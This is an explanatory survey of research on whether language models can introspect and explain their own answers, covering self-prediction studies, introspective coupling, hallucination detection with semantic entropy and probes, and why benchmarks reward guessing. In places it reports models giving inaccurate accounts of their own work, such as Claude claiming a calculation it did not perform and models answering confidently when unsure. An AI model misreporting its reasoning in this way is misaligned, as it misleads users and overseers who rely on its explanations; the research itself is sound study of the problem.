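*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization as near-exact reproduction that usually survives only small changes in wording. An observer can check for it by keeping the familiar wording but changing a detail that matters. For example, a version of the old surgeon riddle might state that the surgeon is the boy's father and then ask who the surgeon is. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on riddles with the trick removed, and about half the time they still answered as if there were one. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually adjusted, but each of the others treated more than a third of these questions as real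 riddles. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), small changes to school problems often reduced the accuracy of the models of the time by over 60%.

A general method should work on cases that the training text doesn't contain. Two-digit sums are a poor test because there are few enough to memorize. There are about 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, so a model that reliably adds randomly chosen pairs is unlikely to be recalling the answers. A method may also work in unfamiliar settings. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active when Claude completed a journal citation, where it had to get from volume 36 to the year 1995. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the year to 1998.

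*MatheMagic* (2025) uses a harder check that changes the rules of arithmetic and gives the model examples of the new rules. Weaker models often kept using ordinary arithmetic even after many examples. Success is good evidence of flexible reasoning, but failure doesn't show that a model memorized ordinary sums, because it may have a general method for them that it can't set aside.

An observer can check whether an explanation is just a standard account by comparing it with the model's mistakes. A slip in carrying often leaves a digit wrong by one. *Close enough?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers. Of 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% differed from the correct digit by an even number, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. The wrong products were also close to the right size, with an average error of 1.1%. If this model claimed to have used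 the schoolbook method, its mistakes would be evidence against that claim. A single mistake is rarely enough evidence, though. Someone who forgot to carry would get 85 for 36 + 59, but a model whose rough estimate was too low could give the same answer.

### When a repeated account is correct

An explanation repeated from a textbook can still be correct. A child who carried the 1, as Claude's reply describes, would get 95. Choi counts a model's justification as correct if it fits the structure of the subject. That standard is enough for someone who only wants to check the sum, but not for an engineer who wants to know which sums the model is likely to get wrong, because the method Claude describes and the one it uses can fail on different sums.

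An explanation learned from textbooks can also describe what the model itself did. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. So knowing that a model learned such steps from textbooks doesn't tell us whether it carried them out.

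A user who wants the schoolbook account to describe what the model did has a better chance of getting that by asking for the working before the answer. Dalton also had the Olmo models write out their working first, then blocked their attention to particular steps. In the two later training stages, blocking the steps that used a carry had more effect on what followed than blocking random steps. All three versions also got more sums right with working written by the final version than with working written by the earlier ones. The middle version depended on its carry steps about as much as the final version did, but without a comparable gain in accuracy, so a model can use written steps without using them well. Still, a model that writes "carry the 1" before its answer may use that step, even if the same words would be untrue as an explanation afterwards.

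## What a model knows about itself that an outside observer could not work out

Anyone who went to school could have given Claude's explanation about carrying the 1. If an outsider would have given the same explanation, there is little reason to think that the person or model giving it introspected. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) turned this idea into a test. It argued that people who explain their own judgements mostly work out what would plausibly cause such a judgement, rather than remember how they reached it. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because of the guests has probably considered why people enjoy parties in general, then checked that nobody they strongly disliked was there.

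### The applicant who spilled her coffee

In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long file about a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts. The file might say that she was attractive, that she had an excellent academic record, that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or that she had been in a serious car accident. The fifth fact was whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated how likeable, intelligent, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, then reported how the facts had affected each rating.

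Because some readers had seen each fact and others had not, the researchers could calculate its actual average effect. They also asked observers, women who had read no file, questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and the real effects |
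|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers knew it just as well (0.98), because everyone has learned that a good academic record suggests intelligence. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports bore little relation to the real effects, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have just a general description of the situation.

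The experiment is weaker than these numbers make it seem. Each correlation is based on averages for only five facts, so one unusual fact could change it a lot. Each woman also read only one version of the file, so the researchers could measure effects on the group but not on any one reader. If the spilled coffee put one woman off but endeared the applicant to most of the others, her correct report would have counted as an error.

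Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other problems with their studies. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. In one study, shoppers strongly preferred whichever of four identical pairs of stockings lay furthest to the right, and nearly all denied that position had mattered, though some may have done so to avoid looking silly. The studies also left open whether people could do better if they paid attention to their thinking as it happened. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) set out to test a version of this objection, that people can report causes accurately when they process information "mindfully".

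### People who did better than their observers

In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the 1977 paper perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet found no research programme that continued its experiments. More recent studies with better methods have supported introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine attributes, such as size or kitchen quality, and participants then reported how much weight they had given each one. The researchers estimated the real weights from each person's choices.

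The average correlation between participants' reported weights and their estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Observers saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. These observers had far more information than those in the job-applicant experiment, so they were harder to outperform.

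Earlier studies of such choices had assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes, but only 40% of these participants did. The rest used shortcuts, such as considering only the most important attribute. By fitting everyone to the same model, the earlier studies probably underestimated how well people know how they make choices. But Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which people rarely do when they buy stockings. The results are good evidence that people have some privileged access to deliberate choices, meaning information about themselves that an observer of the same choices lacks, but not that people would notice the effect of an item's position on a table.

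### One model predicts another

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the test on language models, with a second model as the observer. A typical question asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". To find out what it would write, the researchers gave it the incomplete sentence in a separate conversation. They did not let the model reason in writing before answering the question, since it could then have written out the completion and read off the letter.

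Without special training, the models predicted their own responses about as well as always guessing the most common response would. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on questions about its own behaviour. They also trained other models on the same number of examples of that behaviour, so that these observers had plenty of information about the model they were predicting. The final test used question sets that were not in this training.

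Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted it. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, the difference can't be due to one being the better predictor overall. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama hardly rose after the first 10,000 training examples. The much weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

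Two further results make it unlikely that the models had just memorized facts about themselves. The first concerns how often a model gives each possible response. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time, and a well-calibrated model would predict "a" that often. The training examples contained only each model's most likely response. Even so, on one task, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average error in predicting these frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training it on another model's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3.

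In the second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new examples of questions about itself, but its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour only 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model might work out in its middle layers that it would write "Fuji", then extract the second letter, "u", in later layers. This would explain why the models failed on longer responses. They couldn't predict the tone of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character, presumably because a model can't work out a whole review or story while processing a single token.

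Another failure, which matters more for explanations, appeared when the researchers trained models to predict whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would make them change an answer. Llama predicted its own reaction correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's reaction correctly 76.5% of the time. The models' advantage in predicting what they would say therefore didn't extend to predicting whether outside pressure would change it. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar distinction for people. As *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out, they doubted people's reports of why they think or feel something, but accepted that people know more than observers about what they are feeling or attending to.

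### An observer that is almost the same model

Llama and GPT-4o have different designs and learned from different data. These differences alone might make each bad at predicting the other, even if neither has special access to itself. A nearly identical model would be a better observer. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models, including versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

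The models judged pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The researchers measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to the sentences themselves:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

For the other measure, $\Delta_{\text{asked}}$, they asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of its two possible replies. They then calculated how closely $\Delta_{\text{asked}}$ for each model $A$ followed $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ for every model $B$, including $A$ itself. If a model uses its own probabilities when asked, its $\Delta_{\text{asked}}$ should follow its own $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ more closely than that of a very similar model.

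The more similar two models were, the better one model's replies matched the other's probabilities. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. A second experiment, in which the models chose between two possible next words, also gave no evidence of privileged access. Even within one model, replies and probabilities often disagreed. Both usually favored the grammatical sentence, but their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

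The negative result is limited because the questions were about English, not about the model. A model that has learned grammar can answer them without using the probabilities it would give to the sentences. The study therefore shows that models don't ordinarily use these probabilities to judge grammar. They might still be able to report them if trained to. Binder's models also did poorly before training, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest.

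### Guessing one's own temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's sampling is. If $s_i$ is the list of scores for the possible next tokens and $T$ is the temperature, the probabilities are

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(s_i / T)$$

At a low temperature, the sampler nearly always picks the highest-scoring token, while at a high one it often picks unlikely tokens. In the example that *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* accepted as introspection, a model wrote a short sentence about elephants and then correctly judged from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low.

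In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) repeated this with four GPT and Gemini models, but sometimes asked for a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low temperature after a factual one. In a second experiment, the models also judged sentences that other models had written. They were no better than chance at judging either their own temperature or another model's.

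These models relied on a reasonable theory of what high-temperature text looks like, much as the readers of the job application relied on theories about likeable people. But temperature is unusually hard for a model to report because the sampler applies it after the last layer. The model never receives the number and can only infer it from the words the sampler picked. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has access to states inside its layers.

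### What training can add

Other researchers have given models new habits and then asked the models about them. Betley and colleagues (2025), in a study that Song and colleagues discuss in their grammar paper, trained models to write insecure code. The models could state that their code was insecure, although nobody had described the habit to them or shown them examples of it in the conversation.

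*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment with a more precise target, in which Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different factors. The models then reported those weights accurately. For example, a model might be trained to choose flats as if quiet counted three times as much as size. Because the weights are random, the model can't work them out from common opinions about flats.

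Both results rule out the kind of guessing that Nisbett and Wilson described, but not every kind of inference. An observer with the training examples could notice that the code was insecure, or calculate the weights from the choices. The models may have done something similar during training and stored the result, a possibility that Plunkett and colleagues raised. The reports would then be learned knowledge about the model. They could still help someone without the training data learn what habits the model picked up from it.

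In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe, among other things, what their own internal features represent. The models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other model was more capable. These descriptions are closer to what a user might want from an explanation than the second letter of "Fuji", but the training requires examples from researchers who have already worked out what some of the features represent.

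### Explanations that follow a changing model

Training a model to explain itself creates a further problem, because it can change the behaviour being explained. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one task, the model answered multiple-choice questions containing a hint, such as "Hint: A", and then had to say how its answer would change without the hint. The researchers created the training explanations by running the original model with and without each hint.

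Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it. The training explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. During training, the model's behaviour shifts until it answers B either way. If the model has only memorized its training explanations, its explanation will still be that the answer would change, but if its explanations follow its behaviour, it will be that the answer would stay the same.

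The model's explanations usually followed its behaviour, an effect Guo and colleagues call introspective coupling. When the old explanation conflicted with the new behaviour, the model described the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for judging people's conduct in stories from Reddit and 63% for predicting whether the model would refuse a request.

It appeared only when they also kept the model's behaviour from changing too much. For a question $q$ with training explanation $e$, and an ordinary input $x$ with answer $y$, the training minimized the average of

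$$-\log p(e \mid q) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

The first part rewards the model for giving the training explanation. In the second, KL measures how far the model's answer probabilities $p$ have moved from the original model's $p_0$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With $\lambda = 0$, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations matched the original model better than the current one.

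Coupling seems to depend on whether most of the training explanations are true of the model as it currently is. To test this, the researchers kept rewriting the explanations during training so that a chosen share stayed correct. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were correct, and accuracy collapsed at 60% or below. This is plausibly because the model can learn mostly true explanations by reusing the computation that produces its answers, so the explanations change when that computation does.

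Evidence from inside the model supports this. Guo and colleagues copied activations from one prompt to another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. In the coupled model, changes that affected one tended to affect the other in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained with $\lambda = 0$.

Guo and colleagues also tested something close to the near-twin observer missing from Binder's experiments. They trained another copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the coupled model's behaviour and explanations. This copy explained the coupled model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the coupled model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time. This is stronger evidence for privileged access than a comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, because the copy and the coupled model started out identical.

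The effect also extended to new behaviour. When Guo and colleagues taught a model answers to nonsense questions alongside the usual explanation training, it explained those answers correctly 90.5% of the time without having seen explanations for them. In principle, developers could use such training to detect unwanted changes, such as a model becoming more eager to agree with users.

But each model in the study learned to explain only one type of influence, and the question always told it which one to consider. A loan applicant who asks "why was I refused?" needs the model to identify the influence without that help. The models' reports also describe what they would do in general, so they don't show that a model can look back at one particular answer and identify what produced it.

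### A classifier that sees only the input

A model can appear to report its internal states when it is responding to the text it was given. Singh and colleagues looked for this in two earlier studies that seemed to show introspection. In the first, by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), a model read sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". The researchers gave each sentence one of two labels, calculated from the model's activations. After seeing some labelled examples, the model predicted the labels of new sentences much better than chance.

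The researchers found some of these labels by looking for activations that distinguished moral from immoral actions. The model could therefore have noticed that one label went with bad behaviour without any access to its activations. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with labels based on an arbitrary pattern of activation unrelated to morality. The model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

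Ji-An and colleagues had based other labels on the main ways in which the activations varied. To predict these labels, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the representations of the words before the first layer processed them. Given the same number of examples, the classifier did at least as well as the model. It had no access to the later activations from which the labels came, so the words alone contained enough information to predict the labels.

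In the second study, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) gave models false information that contradicted what they had learned, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to predict how strongly their activations favoured each answer, choosing from three levels. They were right between 42% and 54% of the time, depending on the model and the answer. A classifier given only the two names, in this example "France" and "Rome", was right between 50% and 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on simple properties, such as how common the names are.

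The classifier in this second comparison could learn from up to 450 examples, while the models had only 30. This imbalance doesn't restore support for the original conclusion, because the classifier is only there to test whether a good score is possible without access to internal states. The classifier's score can't show how the model reached its own, and a model might rely on access to its activations even where the input would have been enough. The drop on arbitrary labels is also hard to interpret, because people may know what they are thinking about even though they can't report the activity of a random set of their neurons.

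### What should count as introspection?

Part of the disagreement is over how to define introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* requires only an accurate report that the internal state helped to cause. Song and colleagues object in their temperature paper that this definition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a researcher takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man can correctly report that he has a fever, and the fever caused his report, but he learned of it from the thermometer, as anyone else in the room could.

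They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a more reliable process than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Binder's definition is similar, but compares the model with a stronger one that has the first model's training data. Singh and colleagues also require a second-order representation, meaning that the model represents something about its own internal state, such as that its answer was a guess. It isn't enough for the state to affect what the model writes, because every output depends on internal states. For example, a model that labels a film review positive uses its representation of the review's tone, but people don't normally call that introspection.

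| Standard | What it requires | Judging temperature from one's own sentence | Predicting one's own short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal dependence | The state helps to cause an accurate report | Meets it when the judgement is correct | Probably meets it |
| Advantage over an observer | The model is more reliable than an outsider doing no more computation | Does not meet it | Disputable |
| Second-order representation | The model represents something about its own state | Does not meet it | Not shown |

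The third row reflects the view of Singh and colleagues that a model can predict its own answers by simulating itself, without representing its states as its own. The second row is disputable because of the definition's condition about how much computation an outsider needs. An outsider who can run Llama on "Near the summits of Mount" can read the second letter from the completion, using about the same amount of computation. Read strictly, the definition would exclude Binder's result, though Song and colleagues cite it as evidence of privileged access. The definition works better if the outsider may study the model's past behaviour but may not run the model on the question itself.

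Causal dependence is the most relevant standard for someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer, as long as the model's internal state affects the explanation by some route other than the visible text. Without such a route, the explanation is an after-the-fact guess. An advantage over observers is evidence that the route exists, and it also indicates whether asking the model is worthwhile. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, models' own explanations had a small advantage over other models' explanations, but this is only weak evidence of such a route because shared habits could also produce it.

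A second-order representation matters more for claims about self-awareness than for the accuracy of a model's explanations. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect tampering reliably, and an engineer could use it as an alarm, even though it represents nothing about itself. An explanation that depended on the model's states in an equally simple way could also be accurate.

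## Recalled facts and guesses inside an explanation

An explanation usually contains several claims, and a model may have learned one of them and made up the next. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a case from the HalluHard benchmark in which a model cited a real source but invented part of the content it attributed to that source. HalluHard checks whether each cited source exists and, separately, whether it supports the claim. On research questions without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 got the reference wrong 38.6% of the time and the content wrong 83.9% of the time. With web search, the rates fell to 7% and 29.5%.

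Researchers call such confident falsehoods hallucinations. To find the guesses in an explanation, an observer has to check whether the model had learned each claim. Whether a claim describes what caused the answer is a separate question.

### Likely words and likely facts

The probability of a token measures how likely the model is to write it next, not how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose a model always names Paris when asked for the capital of France, but begins its answer with "Paris" half the time, "It's" 30% of the time and "France's" 20% of the time. "Paris" then has a probability of only 0.5 as the first token, although all three answers state the same fact. Longer sentences tend to have even lower probabilities, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the product is about 0.12.

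The opposite error is also possible, because most of the tokens in an invented sentence can be highly probable. A date is almost certain to follow "Adam Kalai was born on", whether or not the model has learned the right one.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because the answer is a single letter. Researchers can use them to check a model's calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains calibration using a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but later training can make calibration worse.

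Knowing that a model is well calibrated isn't enough to tell which of its answers are right. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days could announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated. In an extreme example from *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model trained with one kind of reward got every question wrong but had almost no confidence in any of its answers, so its calibration error was just 0.005.

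A more useful measure here is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Semantic entropy

Asking the same question several times can expose a guess, because guesses tend to vary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

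Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. They wanted to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random draw. They call these answers confabulations, though others use that word more broadly for any sincere-sounding account without a basis in what it describes. Their method has four steps:

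1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten.
2. Another language model sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. The researchers add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals to sum to one.
4. They calculate the entropy of these totals, which measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings.

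If $P(c)$ is the probability of group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

When the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each group can replace $P(c)$, and the results are about as good. Suppose someone asks ten times which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Eight answers name KRAS G12C, which is correct, one names KRAS G12D and one names something else. Then

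$$\mathrm{SE} = -(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.64$$

in nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If all ten answers meant the same thing, the semantic entropy would be 0. If all ten differed, it would be $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. A cruder measure that counted every wording separately would also give 2.30 for ten paraphrases of one correct answer.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers. Ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, but this method improved with model size, so it may compare better when used on today's models than it did on the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models tested.

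Sorting answers by meaning requires judgement. One model sometimes gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The method counted these as different answers and wrongly flagged them as guesses.

Explanations need an extra step because they contain many claims. A model asked twice for a paragraph about someone's life may describe the person's family one time and their career the next, and we can't tell from this variation whether it has learned the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each paragraph into separate claims. A model wrote questions that each claim would answer, and the original model answered each question three more times. The researchers then averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each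 claim was likely to be true.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler version for single claims. It draws 25 new responses and records whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The entropy of these three groups can be misleading because it is zero whenever all 25 responses fall in the same group, even if they all contradict the claim or none of them mentions it. An invented detail that appears only once could therefore get the same score as a well-known fact.

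Some recent methods detect hallucinations with less computation. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the average and highest token entropy in a single answer into one score. On eight sets of questions and ten models, this score performed statistically on par with methods that need many samples. Other researchers train classifiers to estimate semantic entropy from a model's activations, or to find unsupported statements in long answers, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

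### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Activations can also indicate what a model can recall before it writes anything. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they searched the activations for features that distinguished the two groups.

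Some features distinguished known names from unknown ones in all four categories. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another for the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine". The features for unknown names were also more often active for songs released after the models were trained.

Changing these features changed whether the model answered. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. Strengthening that feature could also make the model decline a question about a famous player, and removing it led to far fewer refusals. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name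 feature. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. When a model recalls a fact about someone, its later layers attend to the person's name and extract information from the activations there. The unknown-name feature reduces this attention, even for a famous name.

Recognising a name doesn't mean the model knows a particular fact about it. It may recognise a film but have to guess the director. Gemma's own answers were an even worse guide to what it knew. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know.

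Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for a feature that would predict errors about individual facts. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, the best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732, based on activations from just before the answer began. It also responded to ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

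### Knowing more than the answer reveals

Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, instead of looking for a single feature. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with other methods, including a probe trained to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The probe scored 0.687 on average and did worse on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. Semantic entropy doesn't have this weakness because it needs no examples of right and wrong answers.

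Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, investigated why models answer questions when their activations already contain signs that they shouldn't. For the first token of the model's reply, the researchers subtracted the highest score for a token that would begin a refusal, such as "I don't know", from the highest score for one that would begin an answer. A positive difference means the model favours answering.

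In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this difference distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components in the earlier layers tended to push towards an answer, and later ones counteracted this, often too weakly. A small classifier trained on these components' activations was correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the models.

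So a model can have information that would justify caution and still answer. But most of the unanswerable questions in this study had no definitive answer or came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. A classifier that recognises such questions won't necessarily recognise a question about an ordinary fact the model never learned.

### Letting the model pass on a question

A model that writes "I'm not sure" may only be repeating how people express doubt. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids this problem by adapting tests for animals, which can't describe their confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how well an imaginary teammate did on 50 questions. It then chooses whether to answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate, trying to get the team as many right answers as possible. A model that can tell what it knows should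 keep the questions it can answer and pass the rest to the teammate.

Ackerman compared the models' choices with their earlier answers to the same questions, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and question length. Many of the 17 models were more likely than chance would predict to keep questions they had got right, but the correlation was at most 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation between keeping a question and the model's earlier confidence, measured by its probabilities for the options A to D, reached nearly 0.5.

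Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used this ability well enough for its team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone. The team gained 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on general facts. Some models relied on misleading cues. Several, for example, passed on questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave reasons for its choices without being asked, and these often contradicted one another. Ackerman takes this as a sign that no real internal signal was guiding its choices.

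The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, without its previous answer, and is asked for a different answer because the first was wrong. In the comparison condition, it is told only that the first answer was lost. A model that can anticipate its own answer should give a different answer more often when told the first was wrong than when told it was lost.

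Many models did, although even the best made only about half of the changes they should have. They could have done this by choosing at random or picking an implausible option, so Ackerman checked which answers they switched to. A model that avoids its first choice should often pick its second. In an interim report, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, GPT-4o did so in 73% of its changes on factual questions, compared with the 33% expected from choosing randomly among the other three options. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of questions that none of the alternative strategies could explain.

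Binder's models needed special training to predict their own answers, and these models had none. Still, they were more likely to change low-confidence answers than high-confidence ones. A model that could reliably predict its own answers should have changed the high-confidence ones too. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and newer models generally did better than older ones, so current models may have improved further.

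### Why models guess

Models often guess even though they have some information about what they know. Kalai and colleagues trace this problem to both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns spelling from many examples that follow the same patterns, but no pattern connects a person's name to their birthday. A model that has never read the date can only spread its probability over the possible dates, nearly all of which are wrong.

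Their argument compares writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of recognising one. Any language model can do the second task by classifying a statement as true if its probability exceeds a threshold. If the model makes many mistakes in this task, it must also write many false statements:

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

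Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, the fraction is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining also tends to keep $\delta$ small.

For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appears exactly once in the training text gives a minimum expected error rate. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. This estimate draws on Alan Turing's finding that the share of things seen only once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen.

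Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point, so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more right than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

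The remedy they propose is to include the scoring rule in each question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If a model's chance of being right is $p$, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which is the same as $p > t$. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

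In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and gave no final answer if the two responses disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so the safeguard would have lowered their rank on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

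### Is grading really to blame?

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid it by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. They disagree partly over the definition of hallucination, since Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct output, presumably including "I don't know."

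Human preferences may also matter. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, and training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model. This account fits explanations particularly well because a user who asks "why?" will usually prefer a clear reason to an admission that the model can't tell, even when the admission would be more accurate.

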